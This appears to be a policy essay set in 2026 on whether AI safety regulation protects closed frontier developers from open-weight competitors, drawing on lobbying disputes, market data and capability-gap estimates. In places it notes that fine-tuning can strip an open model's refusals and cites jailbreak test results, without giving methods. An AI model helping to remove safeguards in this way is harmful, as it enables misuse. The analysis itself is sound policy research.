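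In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before letting any foreign person use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers (Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The interruption to Fable 5 wasn't permanent, since FAR.AI tested the model in July.

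A closed developer's control over its weights helps it defend its model, but also made the shutdown possible. So the most disruptive federal measure described here fell on a closed developer, while the review apparently left its open-weight rivals alone, which is the opposite of what we would expect from premise 5.

One argument for the exclusion is that testing an open-weight model's safeguards is pointless when users can remove them. MacCarthy replies that fine-tuning can remove a closed model's safeguards too, though a closed developer can refuse to run the fine-tuning. A better reason to include open-weight models is that a review can also measure their capabilities, and those results remain relevant after someone removes the safeguards. CAISI has tested the capabilities of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, so the federal government examines some open-weight models outside the review.

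The exclusion could also encourage developers to publish their models' weights, a step that nobody can reverse. If the safety programme's review delayed closed models by several weeks, a company such as Meta could avoid the delay by releasing an open-weight model instead.

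## The charge that safety rules protect incumbents

The state laws cost small developers little, but several of the largest AI companies have asked for stricter rules, and critics accuse them of wanting protection from competition. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry gains control of the rules that should restrain it and uses them for its own benefit. George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often want regulation because the state can keep out newcomers and hold back substitutes. Butter producers, for example, would like the government to suppress margarine. Each producer stands to gain enough to make lobbying worthwhile, while each margarine buyer loses too little to fight back.

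An open-weight model is a substitute for a paid one, so closed developers could gain from restrictions on it, and the same restrictions might also protect the public. Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) describes this mix of private gain and public benefit using American bans on Sunday liquor sales. Baptists supported the bans on moral grounds, and bootleggers liked them because they closed the legal shops for a day. The bootleggers gained whether or not the Baptists were right about drink. In AI, one company can be in both positions. People at Anthropic may sincerely believe that powerful open-weight models are dangerous, and the company would probably earn more if there were fewer of them.

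### The dispute of July 2026

David Sacks, a technology investor who was then the White House's "AI czar", made the charge in October 2025. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" and held it mainly responsible for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups. In March 2026 he objected to a "permissioning regime", in which developers would need Washington's permission to release a model. But he also said Anthropic's reasons might be ideological, according to the conservative site MRC Free Speech America (2026).

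In June, Anthropic proposed giving the government standing authority to block frontier models that failed independent safety tests, with penalties tied to a company's global revenue. This was close to what Sacks had feared. About five weeks later, Moonshot launched Kimi K3. Sacks responded that the United States was in danger of losing the AI race to China, and criticised "companies seeking regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026).

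Reports then appeared that parts of the Trump administration were considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. On 24 July, 77 organisations responded with an open letter, according to PPC Land. Microsoft's copy of the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), later listed more than 200 signatories, including Nvidia, Meta, Amazon, Reflection, and hosts such as Together AI and Fireworks. The signatories accept that developers lose control of weights once they release them, but argue that prohibition is the wrong response. They say open weights strengthen competition, give defenders access to capable models and let outsiders find flaws.

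Google and OpenAI did not sign at first but did so over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Anthropic was the only frontier developer that declined to sign.

Dario Amodei published Anthropic's reply on 27 July. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and opposed banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. He wrote that such a ban would protect American developers from competition but do little about misuse, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Instead, he asked for tighter controls on chip sales to China, action against large-scale copying of American models through their outputs, and mandatory safety testing.

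The tests would cover cyber, biological and alignment risks, and every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, would have to undergo them before release. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. Amodei thinks testing should determine whether open weights are riskier and whether developers can reduce the risk. He adds that testing would have to be global to be effective, so even the Chinese government would need to take part.

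The letter's signatories have commercial interests too. Nvidia can sell more chips if many companies run their own models, and Together AI and Fireworks earn money by hosting models that others publish. Stigler noted that butter producers want more bread as well as less margarine. Free models increase demand for chips and hosting in the same way that bread increases demand for butter.

### How a uniform test could work like a ban

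Critics object that a test which open weights can't pass is a ban under another name. A simple model shows when they would be right. Suppose a regulator estimates the harm that people could do with a model if it had no safeguards, C, and the share of that harm its safeguards prevent, s. The regulator allows release if

C × (1 − s) ≤ 1

where 1 is the most harm it will tolerate. A closed model with C = 10 passes if its safeguards prevent at least 90% of the harm. If the developer publishes the same model and people can cheaply remove the safeguards, s falls to about 0 and the model fails by a factor of ten. An open-weight model can pass only if C is 1 or less.

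The same test therefore limits the capability of open-weight models, but only sets a standard of protection for closed ones. If closed developers improved their safeguards from 90% to 99%, they could release models with C = 100, while the limit for open weights would stay at 1. The critics would be right only about the most capable open-weight models. An open-weight developer could lower C by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, though this seems more promising for biology than for cyberattacks.

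Defenders of the test can accept all this and still call it neutral, because the regulator tolerates the same amount of harm from everyone and the results differ because the risks do. Car makers whose brakes fail an inspection can't complain that the inspection favours makers of better brakes. OpenAI's head of global affairs argues in Lehane (2026), *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, that most open models compete on cost, control and speed, not at the frontier. A frontier test would not cover those models, at least at first. But if the threshold stayed fixed while cheaper models improved, the test would gradually cover more of them.

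The exemption is also a less convincing answer to the capture charge than Amodei suggests. Models weak enough to be exempt probably wouldn't take many customers from Claude. The rivals that could push down a frontier developer's prices have models good enough to require testing.

A test of total harm would block even an American model no more dangerous than Kimi K3, which anyone can already download. Reflection's practice of comparing a release with similar models would avoid this, but then the least careful developer would set the standard for everyone. The formula also leaves out benefits. Stout argues in *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) that defenders need cheap models they can run themselves, because a $200-a-month subscription can't protect billions of devices.

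Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, takes the dangers of advanced AI seriously but counts concentration of power as one of them. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski points to an Anthropic policy that could quietly worsen Claude's answers when a customer seemed to be using them to train a competing system. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism, but Konwinski objects that the company thought the decision was its to make. This is a good argument for giving such decisions to a public body, but a weaker one against safety tests, since without them the frontier developers decide for themselves what is safe.

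### The problem of Chinese models

Sacks argues that strict rules would protect Anthropic from competition, but also that they would let China win because Chinese laboratories would ignore them. These arguments are hard to reconcile, because if the rules didn't stop Kimi K3, Anthropic would still face its cheapest serious competitor while waiting for approval to release its own models.

Both arguments could be right if the rules mainly stopped American open-weight developers, which regulators can penalise more easily than Moonshot. Stout points out that even putting Moonshot on a trade blacklist wouldn't stop an American from downloading a public model. The emergency-powers law that presidents use for sanctions also exempts informational materials. Restrictions on services would be more likely to survive in court, so regulators might be able to enforce a mandatory test on Chinese models only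 through the American companies that host them.

Some officials and analysts nevertheless want all developers to face the same review. MacCarthy argues for including open-weight models in the federal review, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones. Axios noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* that the United States had no detailed safety standards for its own models at the time.

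In October 2026, the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposed a trade. The large developers want a safe harbour from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats and the copying of their models. In return, any developer that used the safe harbour would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once those models had passed independent risk evaluations.

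This would make the companies that gain from cooperating give something back to their competitors' customers, and it would give start-ups a dependable supply of American weights to build on. However, the evaluations would raise the same question about removable safeguards. Unless the law defined "capable" carefully, a developer might meet its obligation by publishing only models too old to threaten its sales. Regular free releases from the largest companies could also hurt smaller developers that publish their own weights.

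### What the companies' choices suggest

If Anthropic wanted regulation mainly as a barrier, we would expect it to prefer rules that bind other companies. But Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, which covers large frontier developers, and asked for more detailed disclosure of tests and safeguards. It also warned that the law's compute threshold might miss some powerful models. Amodei says that the company tries to propose rules that slow down frontier developers and help smaller ones, as Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*

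This is only modest evidence against the charge, because in Salop and Scheffman's model, a firm can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its rivals' costs by more.

OpenAI's change of mind about SB 53 is even harder to interpret. In 2025 it lobbied against the law, warning that large firms could absorb compliance costs that early-stage teams often couldn't. In August 2026, a month after its models broke into Hugging Face, it asked California to require monitoring of models during training and testing, along with stronger cybersecurity. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI had already strengthened its own safeguards, at what it called "great cost". The break-in gave OpenAI a good reason to take the danger more seriously, but a company that has already paid for safeguards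 also loses little when the law requires its rivals to add them.

OpenAI's signature on the open letter is also weak evidence of its motives. A closed developer that wanted to suppress open weights presumably wouldn't sign, but OpenAI publishes some weights itself, and the letter doesn't commit it to anything. OpenAI supports mandatory tests, which is consistent with opposing a prohibition. Lehane writes that safety policy shouldn't become "open-weights policy by another name". According to Stout, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, argued shortly before the company signed that open-weight models discourage investment at the frontier. Google's signature is similarly ambiguous because it also publishes some weights and sells closed models.

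The companies' disagreement over Massachusetts is more informative, because the stricter version of the state's frontier safety bill would burden them. Anthropic endorsed a version that required independent testing every six months and let the state's attorney general sue companies that didn't comply. A few weeks later, OpenAI endorsed a different version. The state Senate then passed an even more demanding text on 24 July as part of a $575 million economic development package, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026).

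Under the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), the amendment that set out these duties, large frontier developers would have to:

- publish a report on catastrophic risks and update it at least every 180 days
- pay for an annual audit of whether they follow the law
- have outsiders evaluate the risks of their models at least every 120 days, with access to the most capable ones.

The evaluators would consider a model's safeguards as well as its capabilities, so they could report that anyone can remove an open-weight model's refusals. They would publish their findings, but the state couldn't use them to halt development, according to *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026). The bill would therefore pressure developers of dangerous open-weight models without banning the models.

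Anthropic called the Massachusetts proposal the strongest AI legislation in the country. OpenAI's Donnie Fowler compared Illinois's annual audit to a car inspection, and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and putting it back together. OpenAI argues that these evaluations would delay cybersecurity models that defenders need. OpenAI's *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) says that federal experts should do technical reviews and that states should copy one another's laws. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that by September OpenAI supported independent audits in Massachusetts, but that it and Google still opposed the Senate's wording, which Anthropic and safety groups supported.

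If all the large closed developers saw frequent evaluations as an easy way to exclude rivals, they should all have supported the bill, but Google and OpenAI opposed it. Google's opposition fits self-interest, since its Gemini model did badly in FAR.AI's July tests. OpenAI's is harder to explain that way. Its model did as well as Anthropic's, so if Anthropic backed the bill because it expected to do well in the evaluations, OpenAI had much the same reason to back it. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI cares more about avoiding delay. According to Munis (2026), OpenAI also backed an Illinois bill to limit developers' liability, while Anthropic supported a competing bill.

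Anthropic could still gain from the Massachusetts rules. If each evaluation costs $3 million and the audit costs $2 million, three evaluations and an audit would cost $11 million a year. That is 2.2% of revenue for a developer that earns $500 million. Kahn reports that Anthropic's revenue was running at $65 billion a year in August, so the same expense would be about 0.02% of its revenue. Those prices are guesses, but Anthropic's percentage would be small at any plausible price.

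The company has also worked to get rules like these passed. It paid for a July poll by the MassINC Polling Group, *Massachusetts voters support state oversight of powerful AI models* (2026), which found broad support for such oversight. Its employees gave more than $64,000 to Massachusetts candidates and committees, as Beale (2026) reports in *Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns*. But we can't infer the motive from the lobbying, because people who feared a catastrophe would lobby as hard as people who wanted to keep out competitors.

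### Why motive doesn't settle the effect

A rule can entrench large companies even if nobody intended it to. Google gained market share when the GDPR took effect, and we can explain this without assuming that Google wanted the law. Similarly, a law requiring refusals to survive fine-tuning would exclude nearly all capable open-weight models, even if every legislator wanted those models to succeed.

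Self-interested companies can also support good rules. In 1986, DuPont, then the largest maker of CFCs, backed international limits on them when it had a good chance of selling the replacements. The limits still helped protect the ozone layer. Mandatory testing that prevented a pandemic would be worth having even if Anthropic had proposed it to make money.

Kahn makes a similar point about restaurants. Large chains probably find food safety rules easier to follow than small restaurants do, but San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and the public is better off with the rules. The comparison works well for small closed developers, who can buy or build better safeguards much as a restaurant can clean its kitchen, but less well for open-weight developers, who can't buy refusals that last.

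Motives matter more when outsiders can't check the facts. Legislators rely on frontier developers for much of what they know about the risks, and a company that gains from a rule has a reason to overstate the danger. Independent evaluators could reduce that dependence, provided the companies don't control them. Under the Massachusetts text, developers may pay their evaluators at market rates but may not tie payment to the result. The attorney general must also look into public or pooled funding.

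### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November (Franzen, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, 2026). The law firm WilmerHale expects more congressional investigations of AI companies and advises clients to check that their voluntary commitments match what they tell Congress and regulators (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026). Such investigations could uncover better evidence of motive than public endorsements, because Congress can demand internal documents.

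Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, says that members of the new Congress want heavy regulation, but that any bill would have to survive a veto from a president who prefers light regulation. Since overriding a veto takes two thirds of both houses, a modest law seems more likely than Anthropic's proposal to block unsafe releases.

OpenAI has already offered a more moderate plan, which would write the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then override state rules, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* objects that well-resourced developers already do everything on OpenAI's list, while a smaller company would have to build a department to comply. OpenAI says the duties should apply only to a handful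 of well-funded laboratories, which would answer most of that objection if the law included that limit. Overriding state law could also prevent Massachusetts from requiring its more frequent evaluations.

The Massachusetts House and Senate hadn't agreed on an economic development bill by early December. The House version contains no AI provisions, and negotiators have been working on a compromise since 30 July. The bill will expire unless both chambers pass a final version by 5 January 2027 (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*).

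## Whether open-weight developers are losing ground

If safety were already entrenching frontier developers, buyers would be rejecting open-weight models because of weak safeguards, and developers would be keeping weights private because of safety duties. Open-weight developers could also fall behind because they lack the chips to train better models, the users whose requests they could learn from, or the revenue to pay for the next model. Any of these shortages could protect frontier developers' profits just as well, but cheaper robustness or weaker safety laws would not fix them.

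Open-weight models are gaining users quickly and have narrowed the capability gap with frontier models, though they bring in little money. But the rules in force so far are weak, so this doesn't show whether open-weight developers would lose ground under stricter ones.

### The gap in capability

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, UK AISI estimated in July 2026 that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones in cyberattack skills. The gap had been 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI matches each open-weight model with a closed model that performs about as well, then counts the months between their release dates.

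AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI also ran a simulated attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and wasn't a leading model for cyberattacks when it was released. The estimate of 4 to 7 months therefore describes GLM-5.2, while DeepSeek was further behind on the longer attack.

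The open-weight models were much cheaper to run. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, although AISI did not run the open-weight models on their developers' own services. AISI also made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, so it may have slightly underestimated what they can do.

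Broader measures give a similar gap. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites an average of about four months from the research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks. Mozilla's own estimate of 4.4 months uses data from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI models can complete. For closed models, that length doubles every 5.5 months, so a lag of 4.4 months means that they can handle tasks

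2^(4.4 / 5.5) ≈ 1.74

times as long as open-weight models can. For open-weight models, the length doubles every 3.9 months. At those rates they would catch up in about 11 months, but copying an advance is easier than making one, so they may well slow down as they get closer.

The gap also varies with the type of work. In blind votes by developers, Kimi K3 ranked first at coding website interfaces. On professional knowledge work, Claude Fable 5 leads Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points, which means winning about 63% of comparisons between the two.

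All these estimates compare released models, so they leave out unreleased ones. If a closed developer waited four months to release a finished model and an open-weight developer waited one, a gap of 4 to 7 months between releases would mean a gap of 7 to 10 months between finished models. Chinese companies also have unreleased models, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), so the true adjustment may be smaller than three months.

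The gap between released open-weight and closed models could also widen again. In April 2026, AISI saw some of its largest jumps in cyber capability, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and it warns that its estimate is not a prediction of whether open-weight models will match them. Kimi K3, released in July, still completed far fewer steps of a simulated network attack than the leading American models.

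### More use, little revenue

No single source covers the whole market. OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* describes traffic on a platform where customers can choose among models from dozens of laboratories. The software company Databricks publishes an index that draws on more than 10,000 organisations, according to Le Monde Informatique's *IA en entreprise* (2026). Blake's *Open-Weight AI Model Use Quadrupled in Enterprises* (2026) reports the index's main figures. Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, published *2026: The State of Enterprise AI*. That report relies mainly on a September survey of 400 American decision-makers, according to 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026). The financial software company Ramp looks at what American businesses pay for. To estimate the use of open models, Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* counts customers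 of platforms that serve many models, which is an imperfect proxy.

| Source | What it measures | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter | Open-weight share of tokens on its platform | 31% (December 2025) | 78% (late November 2026) |
| Databricks | Open-weight share of tokens on models it hosts | 7.3% (July 2026) | 30.9% (November 2026) |
| Menlo Ventures | Open-weight share of companies' AI use | 11% (2025) | 19% (2026) |
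| Ramp | Share of AI-buying businesses that pay for model-serving platforms | 4.5% (January 2026) | 6.1% (July 2026) |

The four shares differ in size because they cover different customers. People who use OpenRouter can easily switch to a cheaper model, and Databricks' figure leaves out whatever its customers buy directly from Anthropic or OpenAI. But all four shares are rising. BigDATAwire reported that the open share of business use had fallen from 19% to 13% in the first half of 2025 as the performance gap widened. Capability seems to explain both the fall and the recovery.

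Open-weight models' share of spending is much smaller. Menlo Ventures puts it at 4%, which is about what we would expect from the average prices it found, $0.13 per million tokens for open models and $0.70 for closed ones:

(0.19 × 0.13) / (0.19 × 0.13 + 0.81 × 0.70) ≈ 4%

The share of companies' AI spending that went to the frontier developers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google rose from 50% to 69%, even as open-weight models handled a growing share of the work.

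Some customers have switched to open-weight models to save money. Lindy, a start-up with 25 employees, replaced Claude with DeepSeek V4 as its default model and says its costs for running models fell by about 95%, according to 凤凰网's *美国企业开源AI支出89%流向中国模型，调用量连续28周超美国* (2026). The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase almost halved its AI spending by making GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.7 the defaults for its engineers. But most businesses seem to be adding open-weight models rather than replacing closed ones. Ramp found that 96.4% of the businesses using model-serving platforms also paid OpenAI or Anthropic.

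Open-weight models may still limit what frontier developers can charge. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Fable 5 made up only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic. Ramp's lead economist takes this as a sign that businesses won't pay extra for the best model when a cheaper one is good enough. But Ramp also notes that American labs haven't made the broad price cuts we might expect if they were losing many customers.

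Open-weight developers look much weaker financially than they do in usage. Nolan reports that DeepSeek earned about $71 million in the first seven months of 2026, roughly $120 million a year at that rate. Anthropic's annualized revenue in August was more than 500 times that. A developer that publishes its weights has to compete with every other company that hosts them. Moonshot is trying to recover some of the revenue that goes to other hosts by asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of what they would earn from services using Kimi K3. Hedlin writes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026) that some open-weight laboratories struggle to raise capital because investors are wary of a product with free weights.

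Open-weight developers' low revenue could entrench frontier developers, since revenue pays for the next model. But that revenue is low because prices are low and copies are free, and it would stay low even if robustness cost nothing. Popularity doesn't protect an open-weight developer for long. *The ATOM Report* (2026), which tracks open models, found that Meta's share of tokens on hosting platforms fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August, as customers moved to Chinese models.

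### What buyers ask for

There is little direct evidence that robustness affects purchases. The best survey evidence is from Mozilla, which found that 26% of 1,411 developers named security, privacy or compliance as a challenge with open models, almost as many as named computing costs (27%). Developers who had given up on open models were more likely than current users to mention practical difficulties with running them, but not noticeably more likely to name either of the other two problems.

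"Security, privacy or compliance" also covers much more than resistance to attack. Mozilla points out that closed vendors usually offer SOC 2 reports, in which an auditor examines a company's security controls, and terms that satisfy HIPAA, the US medical privacy law. These help a hospital trust a supplier with patient records, but they don't show how easily someone could jailbreak the model.

The same ambiguity affects an older result that seems to favour the entrenchment argument. In Menlo's 2024 survey, which Willison (2024) quotes, 46% of organisations named security and safety as a reason for changing models, and 44% named price. A company worried about leaks of its own data could have named security and then chosen an open-weight model it could run itself.

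Kulp (2026), in *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches*, reports that open-weight models are more popular in highly regulated industries than elsewhere. If buyers considered these models unsafe, banks and hospitals should be among the first to reject them. The likely reason for their popularity is control over data, since a bank that runs the model on its own machines doesn't have to send customer records to anyone. Law firms have similar worries about confidentiality, and the legal technology company Harvey recently built a model on Kimi K3.

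Not all governments have avoided open weights. In June, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen, Lawfare reports. In the United States, Hedlin has proposed that some federal agencies give preference to secure American open-weight models. Insurers could also create demand for robustness by charging companies more for using poorly defended models, but there is little public evidence that they do.

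Cloud hosts could make open-weight models more attractive to cautious buyers by adding their own filters and monitoring. Some hosts filter requests, as the refusals for MiMo V2.6 Pro showed. But safeguards don't seem to be a major obstacle in Moonshot's talks with the American cloud companies. The unresolved issues that Nolan lists are how to divide revenue, who gets access to data, and how to check token usage.

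Changes in market share are consistent with buyers rewarding robustness, but capability may explain them instead. Claude and GPT models did best in FAR.AI's jailbreak tests, and Google's model did much worse. Menlo Ventures found that Anthropic's share of companies' spending on access to models rose from 40% to 55% in a year and OpenAI's rose from 27% to 31%, while Google's fell from 21% to 9%. Menlo attributes these results to capability, and Anthropic and OpenAI also make the leading coding agents. Kimi took 61% of American companies' spending on open-weight models despite its weak safeguards.

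### Why developers withhold weights

Some developers have been restricting access to their models. daily.dev's *Open weights are quietly closing up*, a summary of a May 2026 post, reports that Meta decided to stop publishing its newest weights, Alibaba now offers more of its models only through its own service, and Moonshot and Mistral have adopted stricter licences. The post describes these changes as a threat to price competition and doesn't attribute them to safety. A commercial motive is easy to see, since a company that sells access to its best model doesn't want other hosts to offer the same model for less.

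Some of the decline in openness began before the state laws on frontier AI. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that models with disclosed training data fell from over 79% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025. More publishers also required users to accept conditions or share information before downloading. Meta has since resumed publishing some weights, and the American government considered but rejected a ban on open-weight models, according to Mozilla. Meta's return would be hard to explain if safety duties had caused it to stop publishing weights.

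The more serious threat to open weights comes from the Chinese government, because most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, described the proposal in *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* as a possible shift away from Beijing's long-standing support for open-weight models.

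The draft is milder than that title implies. AsiaOne reports that most AI technology would remain freely exportable, open-source exports would get simplified licensing, and the controls wouldn't cover technology that is already public. But in July, the ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to their best models, and the options included barring public release, according to CNAS (2026).

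One stated reason for the controls is safety, since the ministry wants to prevent the misuse of systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the draft would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code. The ministry also wants to keep important technology from a geopolitical rival. A model that is good at finding software flaws is dangerous if misused and useful to a state, so the two motives would often lead to the same decision.

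China also has reasons to keep releasing open-weight models. In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) argue that open weights help the country make up for its shortage of computing power and give its chipmakers a common model to design for. They expect a tiered system in which companies could release basic models freely, frontier models would need a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in China.

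The draft rules would not cover access through websites, apps and other online services. A Chinese developer could therefore keep selling foreigners access to a powerful model on its own servers, but might need a licence to publish the same model. This would favour developers that host their own models, regardless of their size or how well the models resist attack. American frontier developers would also gain if the rules led to fewer free models abroad.

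Government limits on closed models can help open-weight developers. The day after the United States restricted foreign access to Fable 5 in June, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised it as a model that companies anywhere could download and run themselves. Lawfare describes the release as a response to the restriction. Z.ai can't have trained the model in a day, but it may well have timed and marketed the release to take advantage of the news.

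In the clearest case of a developer withholding weights for safety, Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 while it worked on safeguards, but the weights were public by late October.

### How much open-weight models depend on closed ones

Open-weight developers could also lose ground if their progress depends on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends the stronger model many prompts, collects the answers, discards the bad ones and trains its own model on the rest. If the prompts ask for code, for example, the developer can keep only the programs that pass a test. It doesn't need the stronger model's weights.

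A closed developer can make distillation harder with much the same tools that help it stop misuse, such as hiding its model's reasoning and banning suspicious accounts. Being able to limit distillation would therefore be another benefit of hosting a model, but it would protect the developer's investment even if the copied model were harmless.

The evidence on how much distillation matters is indirect. Cheung and Wang report that leading Chinese AI founders put their country roughly two years behind the United States because it is short of computing power. Yet the best Chinese models are only a few months behind the released American ones. Distillation could explain part of the difference, but so could more efficient training methods and research that American laboratories have published.

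Open-weight developers have also matched or beaten closed models on some tasks, which would be unlikely if they only copied those models' answers. Kimi K3 placed first in interface coding, and Harvey says its model built on Kimi K3 did better than Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on complex legal tasks. These results don't rule out distillation at an earlier stage, because further training can make a model better than the one it learned from.

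Suppose the best open-weight models are five months behind and would be eight months behind without distillation. A completely effective crackdown on distillation would widen the gap to about what it was in 2025. Open-weight models had 31% of OpenRouter's tokens at the end of that year, so they would probably lose customers but remain in the market. The damage would be worse if distillation saves more than three months, or if developers need it to make any progress on the hardest tasks.

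A crackdown might also hurt American open-weight developers more than Chinese ones, since American courts can reach them more easily. Hedlin suggests that closed laboratories should sell American developers the right to train on closed models' outputs. That would give these developers a legal source of training data, but they would depend on their largest competitors to set the price and keep selling.
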